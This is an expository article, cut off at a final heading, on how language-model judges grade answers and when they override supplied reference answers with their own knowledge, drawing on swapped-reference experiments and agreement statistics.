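# Language-model judges that override reference answers and rubrics with their own beliefs

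## What a language-model judge is given and what it should do with it

A language-model judge is a language model used to grade or compare outputs, usually those of other language models. Developers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE are unreliable for open-ended tasks. These scores count the words an output shares with a reference text, but a good answer may share few words with it. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, points out that they do badly on open-ended tasks.

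Judges now do more than score benchmarks. They also provide AI feedback, meaning that their judgments serve as the reward or preference signal for training a model. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each item on a list of criteria as satisfied or not, and a weighted sum of the marks becomes the training reward. Judges also work as automated overseers, which review another model's work or conduct and whose verdicts have consequences, such as blocking an action. In all these roles, people often give the judge material meant to settle the verdict, and problems arise when the judge would have reached a different verdict without it.

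### The prompt and the verdict

A judge's prompt contains instructions, a question and at least one candidate answer to evaluate. It may also contain a reference answer, supplied as the standard of correctness, or a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. The judge's output, called the verdict, is a grade, a score or a choice between candidates. Grading is reference-based if the prompt includes a reference answer and reference-free if it doesn't.

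For factual questions, the usual prompt is the one OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard and reproduces it in full. The judge sees a question, a "gold target" (the reference) and a predicted answer, and returns one letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most of the prompt is worked examples. "San Francisco" passes where the gold target is "San Francisco, California", because the question asked for a city. A misspelled name passes if it is clearly the same name. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" fails as a list of Barack Obama's children, because the extra name contradicts the target. The prompt has no instruction for cases where the gold target itself looks false.

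### Three formats

In an arithmetic problem from the early literature on language-model judges, Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. One model answers $115 and another answers $295.

In single grading, the judge receives one candidate answer at a time. If the reference is "$280" and the candidate is "$295", it should return "incorrect", or a low score if the prompt specifies a scale from 1 to 10.

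In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie. Neither candidate here matches the reference, so a tie is the natural verdict, though a judge could justify preferring $295 because it is closer. A pairwise win therefore doesn't show that the winning answer is right. Judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Evaluators commonly guard against this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if both runs agree.

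In rubric grading, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. A rubric for the bookshop sum might award five points for giving the total as $280 and one point for stating the amount in dollars. The answer "$295" meets only the second criterion, so it scores one point out of six. The first criterion is a reference answer written as a criterion, and many rubrics contain items like it.

In large-scale rubric grading, the judge checks an answer against one criterion at a time, and ordinary code adds up the marks. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians. Some describe things an answer should avoid, so a verdict of "met" lowers the score. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used such criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written overviews that Google shows with its search results, and sent each of the 41,180 criteria to GPT-4.1 in a separate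 request. The judge also doesn't see how many points a HealthBench criterion carries, as Pombal, Rei and Martins note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Where the practice came from

The bookshop sum comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which made the practice standard. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics. The paper compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes by 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

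GPT-4 was weak at judging mathematics. Shown the two answers to the bookshop sum, it declared $295 correct, and its explanation set out the steps properly before adding 100, 90 and 90 to get 295. It answered 280 when asked the same question without the candidate answers, so the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, but it often copied the candidates' mistake into its own solution. When the judging prompt instead included a reference answer that GPT-4 had produced separately, failures fell to 3 of 20. Twenty judgments is a small sample, but the drop is large, and MT-Bench has used references for mathematics and reasoning ever since.

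In this 2023 episode, the judge gave way too easily to text in the prompt, which is close to the opposite of the fault that researchers now study. The judge had also written the reference answer itself. Such a reference can be wrong, and *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found faults in 15 of the 40 that MT-Bench supplies. But it will rarely contradict what the judge would have said anyway. Such conflicts become common only when the reference comes from elsewhere, such as a human expert or an old dataset.

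A reference can also supply knowledge the judge doesn't have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends references for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. If the judge has no belief about the answer, it can follow the reference without setting one aside.

### What the verdict depends on

People who supply a reference tend to assume that the judge computes something like

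verdict = f(candidate, reference).

A program that checks whether two strings match works exactly this way. A judge does not. Lee and colleagues write its verdict as a function of the question, the reference and the candidate together, and the function is the language model itself, with everything it learned in training. A fuller version would be

verdict = J(question, candidate, reference; prior),

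where the prior is what the judge would conclude without the supplied reference, rubric or other evidence. For a question of fact, the prior comes mostly from parametric knowledge, meaning what the model has stored in its weights from training, as opposed to what the prompt tells it. For a sum, it comes from the solution the judge works out. For an essay, it may be little more than a taste in essays.

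We can't stop a judge from overriding references by removing its prior knowledge, because it needs that knowledge to grade. Matching "Burma" to a reference of "Myanmar" requires knowing that they are the same country. The judge also needs the question to tell that "San Francisco" is a complete answer. These judgments are its advantage over string matching. But the weights that store both names of the country also store its capital and population, and the judge can use those facts in its verdict whether or not anyone wants it to.

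Some prompts deliberately bring in the judge's own beliefs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces the prompt for Arena-Hard-Auto, a widely used pairwise benchmark, which requires the judge to write its own answer first and then compare both candidates with it. The judge is therefore still grading against a reference, though one it wrote itself. Krumdick and colleagues vary the source of the reference in their experiments, with three main settings: no reference, one written by the judge, and one written by a human expert.

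Judges' prior beliefs have also become more accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labeled for objective correctness. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched the labels on 66.7% of items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, matched them on 96.4%. A judge that is nearly always right has more reason to distrust a reference that contradicts it, but it is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

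A conflict item is a grading case in which the supplied material and the judge's prior beliefs point to different verdicts. The judge overrides the material if its verdict follows those beliefs, and defers to the material if its verdict follows the material. Ordinary test sets contain few conflict items, so a judge can appear faithful to its references for a long time without facing a conflict. Lee and colleagues created conflict items by swapping in different references, and found that many judges then rejected candidate answers that matched the supplied reference.

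### Two standards of correctness

Whether an override counts as a mistake depends on whether "correct" means that a candidate answer agrees with the supplied reference or that it is true.

Usually these give the same result, but they differ when a reference goes out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SelfAware, a question set from 2023. One question asks for the most populated country in the world, and the reference answer is China. But Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth, demographers at the United Nations, had projected that India would pass mainland China in April 2023, at about 1.426 billion people. By that projection, the reference answer was already out of date when the question set came out.

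| Candidate answer | By agreement with the reference ("China") | By truth about the world |
|---|---|---|
| "China" | correct | incorrect |
| "India" | incorrect | correct |

This is a conflict item for a judge whose parametric knowledge includes the change. Under the first standard, the judge should fail "India", because passing it would override the reference, but under the second it should pass "India".

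Many reference answers to time-sensitive questions are out of date. Jiang and colleagues picked out the questions in five popular benchmarks whose answers can change over time, looked up current answers by automated web search, and found that between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to those questions were outdated by July 2025. The lower figures may be somewhat inflated, because a manual check found that about one in ten retrieved answers did not reflect the evidence found. On 24% of the time-sensitive items in Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong because it did not match the old reference.

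Lee and colleagues adopt the first standard for their experiments because facts change and accepted answers differ between regions, so whoever runs a test may need the judge to accept an answer that its training data contradicts. Some datasets also contain false answers by design, to check whether a model can reason from a premise it knows to be untrue. Anyone can check a verdict against a reference, but checking it against the world requires a trusted source of truth, which the reference was supposed to be. The argument for the second standard is that people mostly use these tests to find out whether a model gets things right, and knowing how well a chatbot agrees with a list of answers from 2023 doesn't help much in choosing one.

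### Measuring a judge

Researchers measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they treat as true. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate answers are labeled correct and 20 incorrect, and the judge grades them as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Labeled incorrect | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, (76 + 10) / 100, or 86%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge fails, 4 out of 80, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it passes, 10 out of 20, or 50%. Medical papers often report sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), as does *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the care of a throat cancer.

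An accuracy of 86% sounds good for a judge that lets through half of the wrong answers. The figure is high because most of the answers are correct, and a judge that passed everything would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the labels each say "correct":

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

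The judge passes 86% of the answers and the labels pass 80%, so by chance they would agree on 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.716 of them. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that passes everything would get, is no better than chance.

The correction can be large. Norman and colleagues found that for all 21 of their judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by at least 33 percentage points, and that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement with two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. Part of the gap may come from items that humans called ties, which the agreement figure leaves out but kappa seems to include.

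Each of these measures takes its labels as given, so its value depends on which of the two standards of correctness the labels follow. If the labels in the example came from a list of references, 6 of the 10 false positives might be answers like "India", which are true but contradict an outdated reference. Relabeling those six by the facts, with every verdict unchanged, would raise accuracy from 86% to 92%, lower the false positive rate from 50% to 29%, and raise kappa from 0.51 to 0.67.

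## What judges do when the reference answer contradicts their knowledge

Lee and colleagues created their conflict items by taking questions with established answers and replacing each reference answer with a false one, called a swapped reference. They then had thirteen language models grade answers against the swapped references. A judge that follows the material it is given should pass an answer that matches the swapped reference and fail one that doesn't, even if the reference looks strange.

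Most of the judges became much less accurate when the reference answer contradicted their knowledge. On science questions, randomly swapping the references reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 98.5% to 49.8%, and that of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 96.0% to 36.2%. But GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any set of questions.

### How the test works

Lee and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions each from three public datasets, NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and used 452 from a fourth, FreshQA. NQ-Open is a short-answer version of Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. PopQA covers both famous and obscure people, places and works. SciQ contains science exam questions, and FreshQA groups its questions by how quickly their answers change.

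Each test item has five parts: a question, its original reference, a swapped reference, and two candidate answers, one matching each reference. The candidates are full sentences because judges usually grade sentences rather than bare names. Human annotators checked the swaps and the candidates.

In one item, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor. Pairing each reference with each candidate answer gives four grading cases.

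| Reference in the prompt | Candidate answer names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct |

The judge grades each case separately with the SimpleQA prompt. The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate answer matches the reference. When the reference is the false answer, Bing Russell, the judge has to mark that answer correct and the true one incorrect.

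Accuracy here counts the verdicts on both candidates for every question. The study's main measure is the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap, or RPAG:

RPAG = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

For GPT-4o on the science questions, the gap is 98.5 − 49.8 = 48.7 points. A gap near zero means the swap made little difference, but it doesn't show that the judge is good, since a judge that tossed a coin would also have a gap of zero. For example, when the swapped references are plausible wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B's gap on SciQ is only 9.2 points, less than half of GPT-4o's. But its accuracy with the original references is just 73.2%, because it passes more than half of the plausible wrong answers even when the true answer is in the prompt.

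The size of the gap also depends on the kind of swap. A random swap uses another answer from the same dataset with the same entity type, such as a person, a place or a number. For example, Shere Khan becomes Bing Russell, and the University of California's 10 campuses become 126. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might really give, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. To investigate causes, the researchers also swapped in very famous people, very obscure people, and the judge's own wrong answers.

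The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which items the researchers kept, and the latest version still contains both. According to the main text, they kept items on which the judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference, but according to a footnote and the appendix, they kept swapped references that all thirteen judges had identified as wrong. The footnote is almost certainly right, because GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original reference on 327 of the NQ-Open questions, and the paper reports 1,000 items for that judge.

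How to interpret the scores depends on which rule was used. Under the footnote's rule, the judge's prior usually matches the original reference, so the swapped reference contradicts it. Under the main text's rule, the prior would match some third answer, and the judge would have no more reason to pass "Shere Khan" than "Bing Russell".

### What the scores would look like for simple judges

Suppose that a judge's prior is Shere Khan and the swapped reference is Bing Russell. How it grades the two candidates depends on how it combines the reference with its prior. Four simple rules give these results:

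| Rule for passing an answer | "Shere Khan" (should fail) | "Bing Russell" (should pass) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the reference | fails | passes | 100% |
| It matches the prior | passes | fails | 0% |
| It matches both (strict judge) | fails | fails | 50% |
| It matches either (lenient judge) | passes | passes | 50% |

With the original reference in place, all four rules score 100%, because the reference and the prior agree.

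An accuracy of 50% with swapped references is ambiguous because a judge that fails every answer and one that passes every answer both get that score, and the same RPAG. To distinguish them, we need the separate results for each pairing, which Lee and colleagues give in an appendix.

The 0% floor also depends on the judge agreeing with the original reference. If the judge believes a third answer and follows only that belief, it fails both candidates and scores 50% on that item. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original on about 10% of SciQ questions and 36% of PopQA questions, so following only its own answers, it would score about 5% on SciQ and 18% on PopQA. We should therefore expect somewhat smaller gaps on PopQA even from a judge that ignores references completely.

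### How the real judges compare

The table gives results for six of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns show how often each judge passed an answer when the reference was swapped.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Passed answers matching the swapped reference | Passed answers contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
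| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

(The pairing figures for Qwen-3-30B-think imply an accuracy of 84.5%, not 85.2%. There are several mismatches like this between the paper's tables, mostly in the figures for original references.)

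GPT-4o comes close to the strict judge. It passed 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that contradicted it, so its verdict was almost unrelated to whether an answer agreed with the reference. This pattern is the most common on SciQ, where six of the thirteen judges failed more than four-fifths of the contradicting answers, as they should have, but also more than two-thirds of the matching ones.

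Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B passed answers that contradicted the reference more often than answers that matched it, which is closer to how a judge would behave if it followed only its own beliefs. No judge's accuracy with swapped references came close to 0% under the SimpleQA prompt. But with an older grading prompt from 2023, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by 74.3 points when the references were swapped, to at most 25.7%.

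Qwen-3-4B-think was a lenient judge. It passed nearly all the answers that matched the swapped reference, but also about three-quarters of those that matched the truth instead, which it should have failed. Its accuracy of 58.3% is not far from GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly failing answers it should have passed. Qwen would therefore make a model's scores too high, and GPT-4o would make them too low.

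GPT-5 mostly follows the reference. Its remaining errors on SciQ are mainly true answers that it passed against a false reference.

The results also vary a lot between datasets. These are the average gaps for all thirteen judges, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 41.4 | 13.1 |
| NQ-Open | 24.0 | 4.6 |
| FreshQA | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| PopQA | 11.6 | 2.0 |

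Lee and colleagues suggest that SciQ has the largest gaps because it tests stable scientific facts, which models learn thoroughly. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, and replacing one person's name with another still gives an answer that makes sense.

The method of choosing random swaps may add to the difference. Many science answers are common nouns, and the labeling scheme puts every answer that isn't a named entity, date or quantity into one leftover class. A random swap within that class could replace "volcanoes" with almost any noun in the dataset. SciQ may therefore have more absurd references as well as better-known facts.

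### Why judges reject answers that match the reference

Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to parametric knowledge. Their most direct test uses questions where the judge's own answer differs from the original reference. For example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state is "separationism", but GPT-4o answers "secularism". When they used the judge's answer as the swapped reference, the gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open. This suggests that neither the grading format nor the swap itself causes the failures.

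However, the same result shows that judges don't always override a reference that contradicts their own answer. On these questions, the original reference disagrees with the judge. If judges always stuck to their own answers, they would do badly with the original references and well with the swapped ones, and the gap would be strongly negative. The gap was close to zero, so the judges must have followed the original references about as well as the swapped ones.

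The main results support this. With the original reference in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 94.5% of the matching answers on NQ-Open, so it rejected 55 of 1,000. Even if all 55 were among the 327 questions where its own answer differed from the reference, it passed 272 of those, or 83%. The same calculation for Llama-3.3-70B gives at least 97%.

Some of these disagreements may be differences in wording. A model may also have guessed its own answer, or it may recognize the right answer once it sees it. The explanation therefore needs to be narrower. Judges readily give up a weak belief, and they override the reference mostly when the belief is strong or the reference makes no sense as an answer.

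A comparison of famous and obscure names fits this account. The researchers took the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views and the 50 with the fewest, and swapped them in wherever the original answer was a person. One item has Dwayne Johnson playing the Elephant Man in place of John Hurt. Another names Jeong Ji-u as the father of Ramkarpal Singh, whose father is Karpal Singh. All the judges tested had larger gaps with the famous names. A model has a great deal of information about Dwayne Johnson, including his films, and can easily rule him out, but it may have almost none about Jeong Ji-u.

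FreshQA gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Gaps were small for questions whose answers change fast and larger for questions whose answers never change. Models presumably have less reliable knowledge of recent events, which could explain the difference, but the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways, such as the type of answer they require.

Whether a judge follows the reference seems to depend more on how well the reference fits the question than on whether the judge can tell that it is false. By the footnote's rule, every judge had identified the swapped references as wrong. On SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B passed 94.1% of the answers that matched a plausible swapped reference, but only 30.3% of those that matched a random one.

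Some judges' explanations also show the override directly. Lee and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from random-swap cases in which asking it to reason had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, it appealed to its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o failed the candidate after writing that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error, and that the answer should be Shere Khan. The researchers picked cases that had gone wrong, so we can't tell from these 50 explanations how common this reasoning is.

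Work on question answering suggests what might be happening inside the model. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that accept both text and images a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked a question about it. Most of the models usually answered from the false statement when the question named the subject in text, but they were more likely to give the fact they had learned in training when the question showed a picture. Google's Gemma-3-12B gave the learned location for 2% of the buildings named in text and 83% of those shown in pictures.

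The researchers traced the difference to timing. Early layers of the network retrieve stored facts about the subject. When the subject appears as text, the model's attention to the contradicting statement suppresses that retrieval. The model takes longer to identify a subject in a picture, so the suppression comes too late. When the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement, the models shifted back toward their stored answers. If judges work similarly, a judge has to suppress its stored facts to follow a false reference, and it overrides the reference when that suppression fails. This is conjecture, since the experiments didn't involve grading.

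### Model size and built-in reasoning

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following swapped references, and call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their conclusion fits the models that answer directly, but not those trained to reason before answering. The table shows the gaps for random swaps, in percentage points.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
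|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Among models that answer directly, size has no consistent effect. The larger Qwen-3 model has larger gaps than the smaller one on all four datasets. Llama-3.1-70B has smaller gaps than Llama-3.1-8B on all four, but Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, has larger gaps than Llama-3.1-70B on three of them. Paraselli and colleagues found a similarly irregular pattern in question answering. For buildings named in text, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the learned location 22% of the time, the 32-billion version 81% and the 72-billion version 35%.

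The three judges with built-in reasoning, GPT-5 and the two Qwen-3 "think" models, have the three smallest gaps on every dataset. Size also helps within this group. On SciQ, the gap falls from 40.0 points for the smaller Qwen-3 thinking model to 13.8 for the larger one. The Qwen models offer the best comparison of judges with and without built-in reasoning, because each thinking model has a counterpart of the same size that answers directly. But the paired models are separate releases and may differ in more than the training to reason.

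On SciQ, reasoning mainly made the Qwen models pass answers that matched the swapped reference. The 30-billion-parameter model passed 14.7% of these without reasoning and 94.4% with it, and the smaller model's rate rose from 18.3% to 92.7%. But the smaller model also began to pass answers that contradicted the reference, 76.0% of them compared with 8.8% for its counterpart. It had become much more lenient with both kinds of answer, and the gap between its two pass rates hardly changed.

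Prompting an ordinary model to reason first is not a substitute for this training. With such a prompt, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the claim that the problem persists. Its accuracy with swapped references never fell below 95.1%, whether the swaps were random or plausible, so the paper's statement that all the judges lose substantial accuracy isn't true of GPT-5. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or training details, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

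### Tests on newer judges

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the full test on models released in 2026. The closest study of frontier models is *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks, with GPT-3.5 answers that three human markers had graded. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 each marked the answers without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false solution that contained, for example, a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. The prompt asked for a mark with no written reasoning.

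Human markers had given 652 of the answers full marks. The judges withheld about 4% to 12% of the marks on these answers when given the official solution or no solution, and about 29% to 60% when given the false solution. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the judges defer to the reference and don't check the physics independently.

A strict judge would produce the same pattern, though. It would mark down a right answer for differing from the false solution, just as GPT-4o failed most of the true answers in the swapped-reference test. The physics study can't separate strictness from deference because it doesn't test how the judges mark wrong answers that match the false solution. The judges didn't defer completely, or the right answers would have lost nearly all their marks. This may be partly because the prompt told judges to give credit for an alternative method if it was clearly correct.

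*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges in a setting where stored knowledge matters little. The judges check an AI agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software. To look up a rental car, for example, an agent has to supply the right vehicle ID. The judge can't have learned this ID in training and has to get it from the earlier steps of the task.

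Four judges received a written reference that named the correct value, then the same reference with only that value replaced by a wrong one. On two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the change made the judges accept correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. This supports the parametric-knowledge explanation that a false reference influences a judge much more when the judge has no stored answer to compare it with.

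The wrong values in the third benchmark came from a mechanical rule, so they resemble random swaps. The judges rarely accepted these values to begin with, and naming one in the reference raised acceptance by at most 20 points. Judges may therefore reject a value that looks out of place even when they have no stored fact that contradicts it. The study used two open Qwen models with reasoning turned off and two specialized scoring models as judges, so the results may not carry over to the strongest general models.

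### Whether absurd references are a fair test

One objection is that the random swaps are too strange to be informative. A human grader who saw Bing Russell listed as Mowgli's enemy would suspect a mistake in the file and might refuse to pass either answer. The SimpleQA prompt gives a judge with the same suspicion no way to report it. On this view, GPT-4o's habit of failing both candidates is a reasonable response to bad data.

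Lee and colleagues reply that the strangeness is intentional, because they needed a controlled conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge. They also argue that a judge should apply the reference whether or not it seems plausible, so failing to do so is a real limitation.

The reply is right about the task as they define it. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was still 34.1 points when the prompt explicitly told it not to override the reference with its own knowledge, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. But the objection does limit how far the largest results apply to everyday grading. With plausible swaps, the average gap was below 5 points on every dataset except SciQ. GPT-4o still lost between 8 and 22 points, but the 49.8% result comes from unusually strange references. A real answer key might look like that if its rows were misaligned with the questions.

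Outdated references are a more common fault, and neither type of swap reproduces them well. An outdated answer used to be true, and the judge may have learned it along with the newer one. The judge could then have a weaker prior against it than against an answer that was never right, so the gaps for plausible swaps are only a rough guide to how judges treat outdated references.

Overrides seem to be rare in everyday grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash and found one error, an override. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which in the dataset meant who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted the candidate's answer that the boy and girl are unnamed, which is true of the characters but does not match the reference.

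*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 on 4,160 responses. The two agreed on 98.2%, although the Gemini grader occasionally used outside knowledge. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary use, but it doesn't show that either grader would follow a reference it had strong reason to think was false.

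## Judging by comparison with the judge's own solution

A judge can recall a fact such as who Mowgli's enemy is, but it has to work out the answer to a new problem. Without a reference answer, it often solves the problem itself and grades the candidate answer against its own solution. If that solution is wrong, the judge may reject correct answers and accept wrong ones that contain the same mistake.

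Krumdick and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. When GPT-4o judged pairwise comparisons on questions it had answered wrongly, its agreement with human graders (kappa) was 0.30 without a reference and 0.83 with a reference written by a human expert.

### How a wrong solution becomes a wrong verdict

One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula takes half the absolute value of a sum, here 0 − 3 − 3 = −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 wrote the reference answer for this question and dropped a minus sign, so it got 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line.

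A judge that grades by comparison works out its own answer and marks the candidate wrong if the candidate's answer differs. If the judge makes the same mistake as GPT-4, it accepts answers that repeat the mistake and rejects correct ones.

| Candidate answer | Verdict if the judge's solution is 3 | Verdict if the judge's solution is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | correct | incorrect |
| 0 (wrong) | incorrect | correct |
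| 6 (wrong) | incorrect | incorrect |

The judge with the wrong solution still marks 6 wrong, the answer a model gets if it forgets to halve the sum. A judge that compares answers with its own wrong solution therefore rejects every right answer, but accepts a wrong answer only if the candidate made the same mistake.

Judges that write out their reasoning often solve the problem themselves and compare the candidate answer with their own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Variation in Verification*, where 15 models graded each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions without references. The researchers then used a language model to check the explanations judges gave for rejecting correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of these explanations contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that returns only a verdict may make the same comparison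 internally, but its output can't show this.

### Grading with no reference, a self-written one and a human one

Krumdick and colleagues needed questions that were hard for the judges but had clear answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, for $21,000 in total, and the task is to work out how the lease affects its 2023 accounts. The solution spreads the cost evenly over the two years and records nine months of it, $7,875, as an expense for 2023, although the company has paid only $3,000 by the end of that year.

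The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human graders marked each of the 1,200 responses three times. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the human marks also showed which questions each judge had answered correctly.

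The table gives each judge's kappa with the human graders on the questions it had answered wrongly. "Own" means the judge's own answer served as the reference.

| Judge | Pairwise, none | Pairwise, own | Pairwise, human | Single, none | Single, own | Single, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
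| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a human reference, no judge did much better than chance in single grading. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its pairwise kappa was 0.78 with no reference, 0.86 with its own answer as the reference and 0.92 with a human reference. In single grading, the figures were 0.46, 0.52 and 0.59.

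In pairwise grading, using the judge's own answer as the reference raised kappa for all five judges on questions they had answered correctly. On questions they had answered wrongly, it lowered kappa for four judges and left Phi-4's unchanged. The margins of error with and without the judge's own answer overlap for every judge, and single grading shows no consistent pattern. But the pairwise results are what we would expect if a written solution makes the judge compare more strictly. The prompt also included the statement that "the reference answer is always correct", even when the reference was the judge's own wrong answer.

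Human references help mainly because they are correct. The researchers also tested references that GPT-4o had written and humans had checked, using only questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and pooling the results from all five judges. On questions the judge had got wrong, kappa was 0.22 with no reference, 0.52 with the checked GPT-4o references and 0.57 with the human ones. Deliberately wrong references brought no such benefit.

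These figures need some caution. GPT-4o failed at most 61 of the 200 questions, so its results on failed questions come from a small set. The human graders also had the expert references, with instructions to treat them as correct. A judge with the same reference will agree with the graders partly for that reason, even if the reference contains an error. At least one reference solution does contain a small error. It uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000, though this doesn't change the rounded answer.

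Judges also passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. This held on average for every type of reference, and the difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own. Comparison can produce this result without favoritism, because if a model repeats its mistake while judging, its new answer will match its earlier one. Human references reduced both the error rates and the difference between a judge's own answers and other models' answers.

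### Why judges without references are lenient

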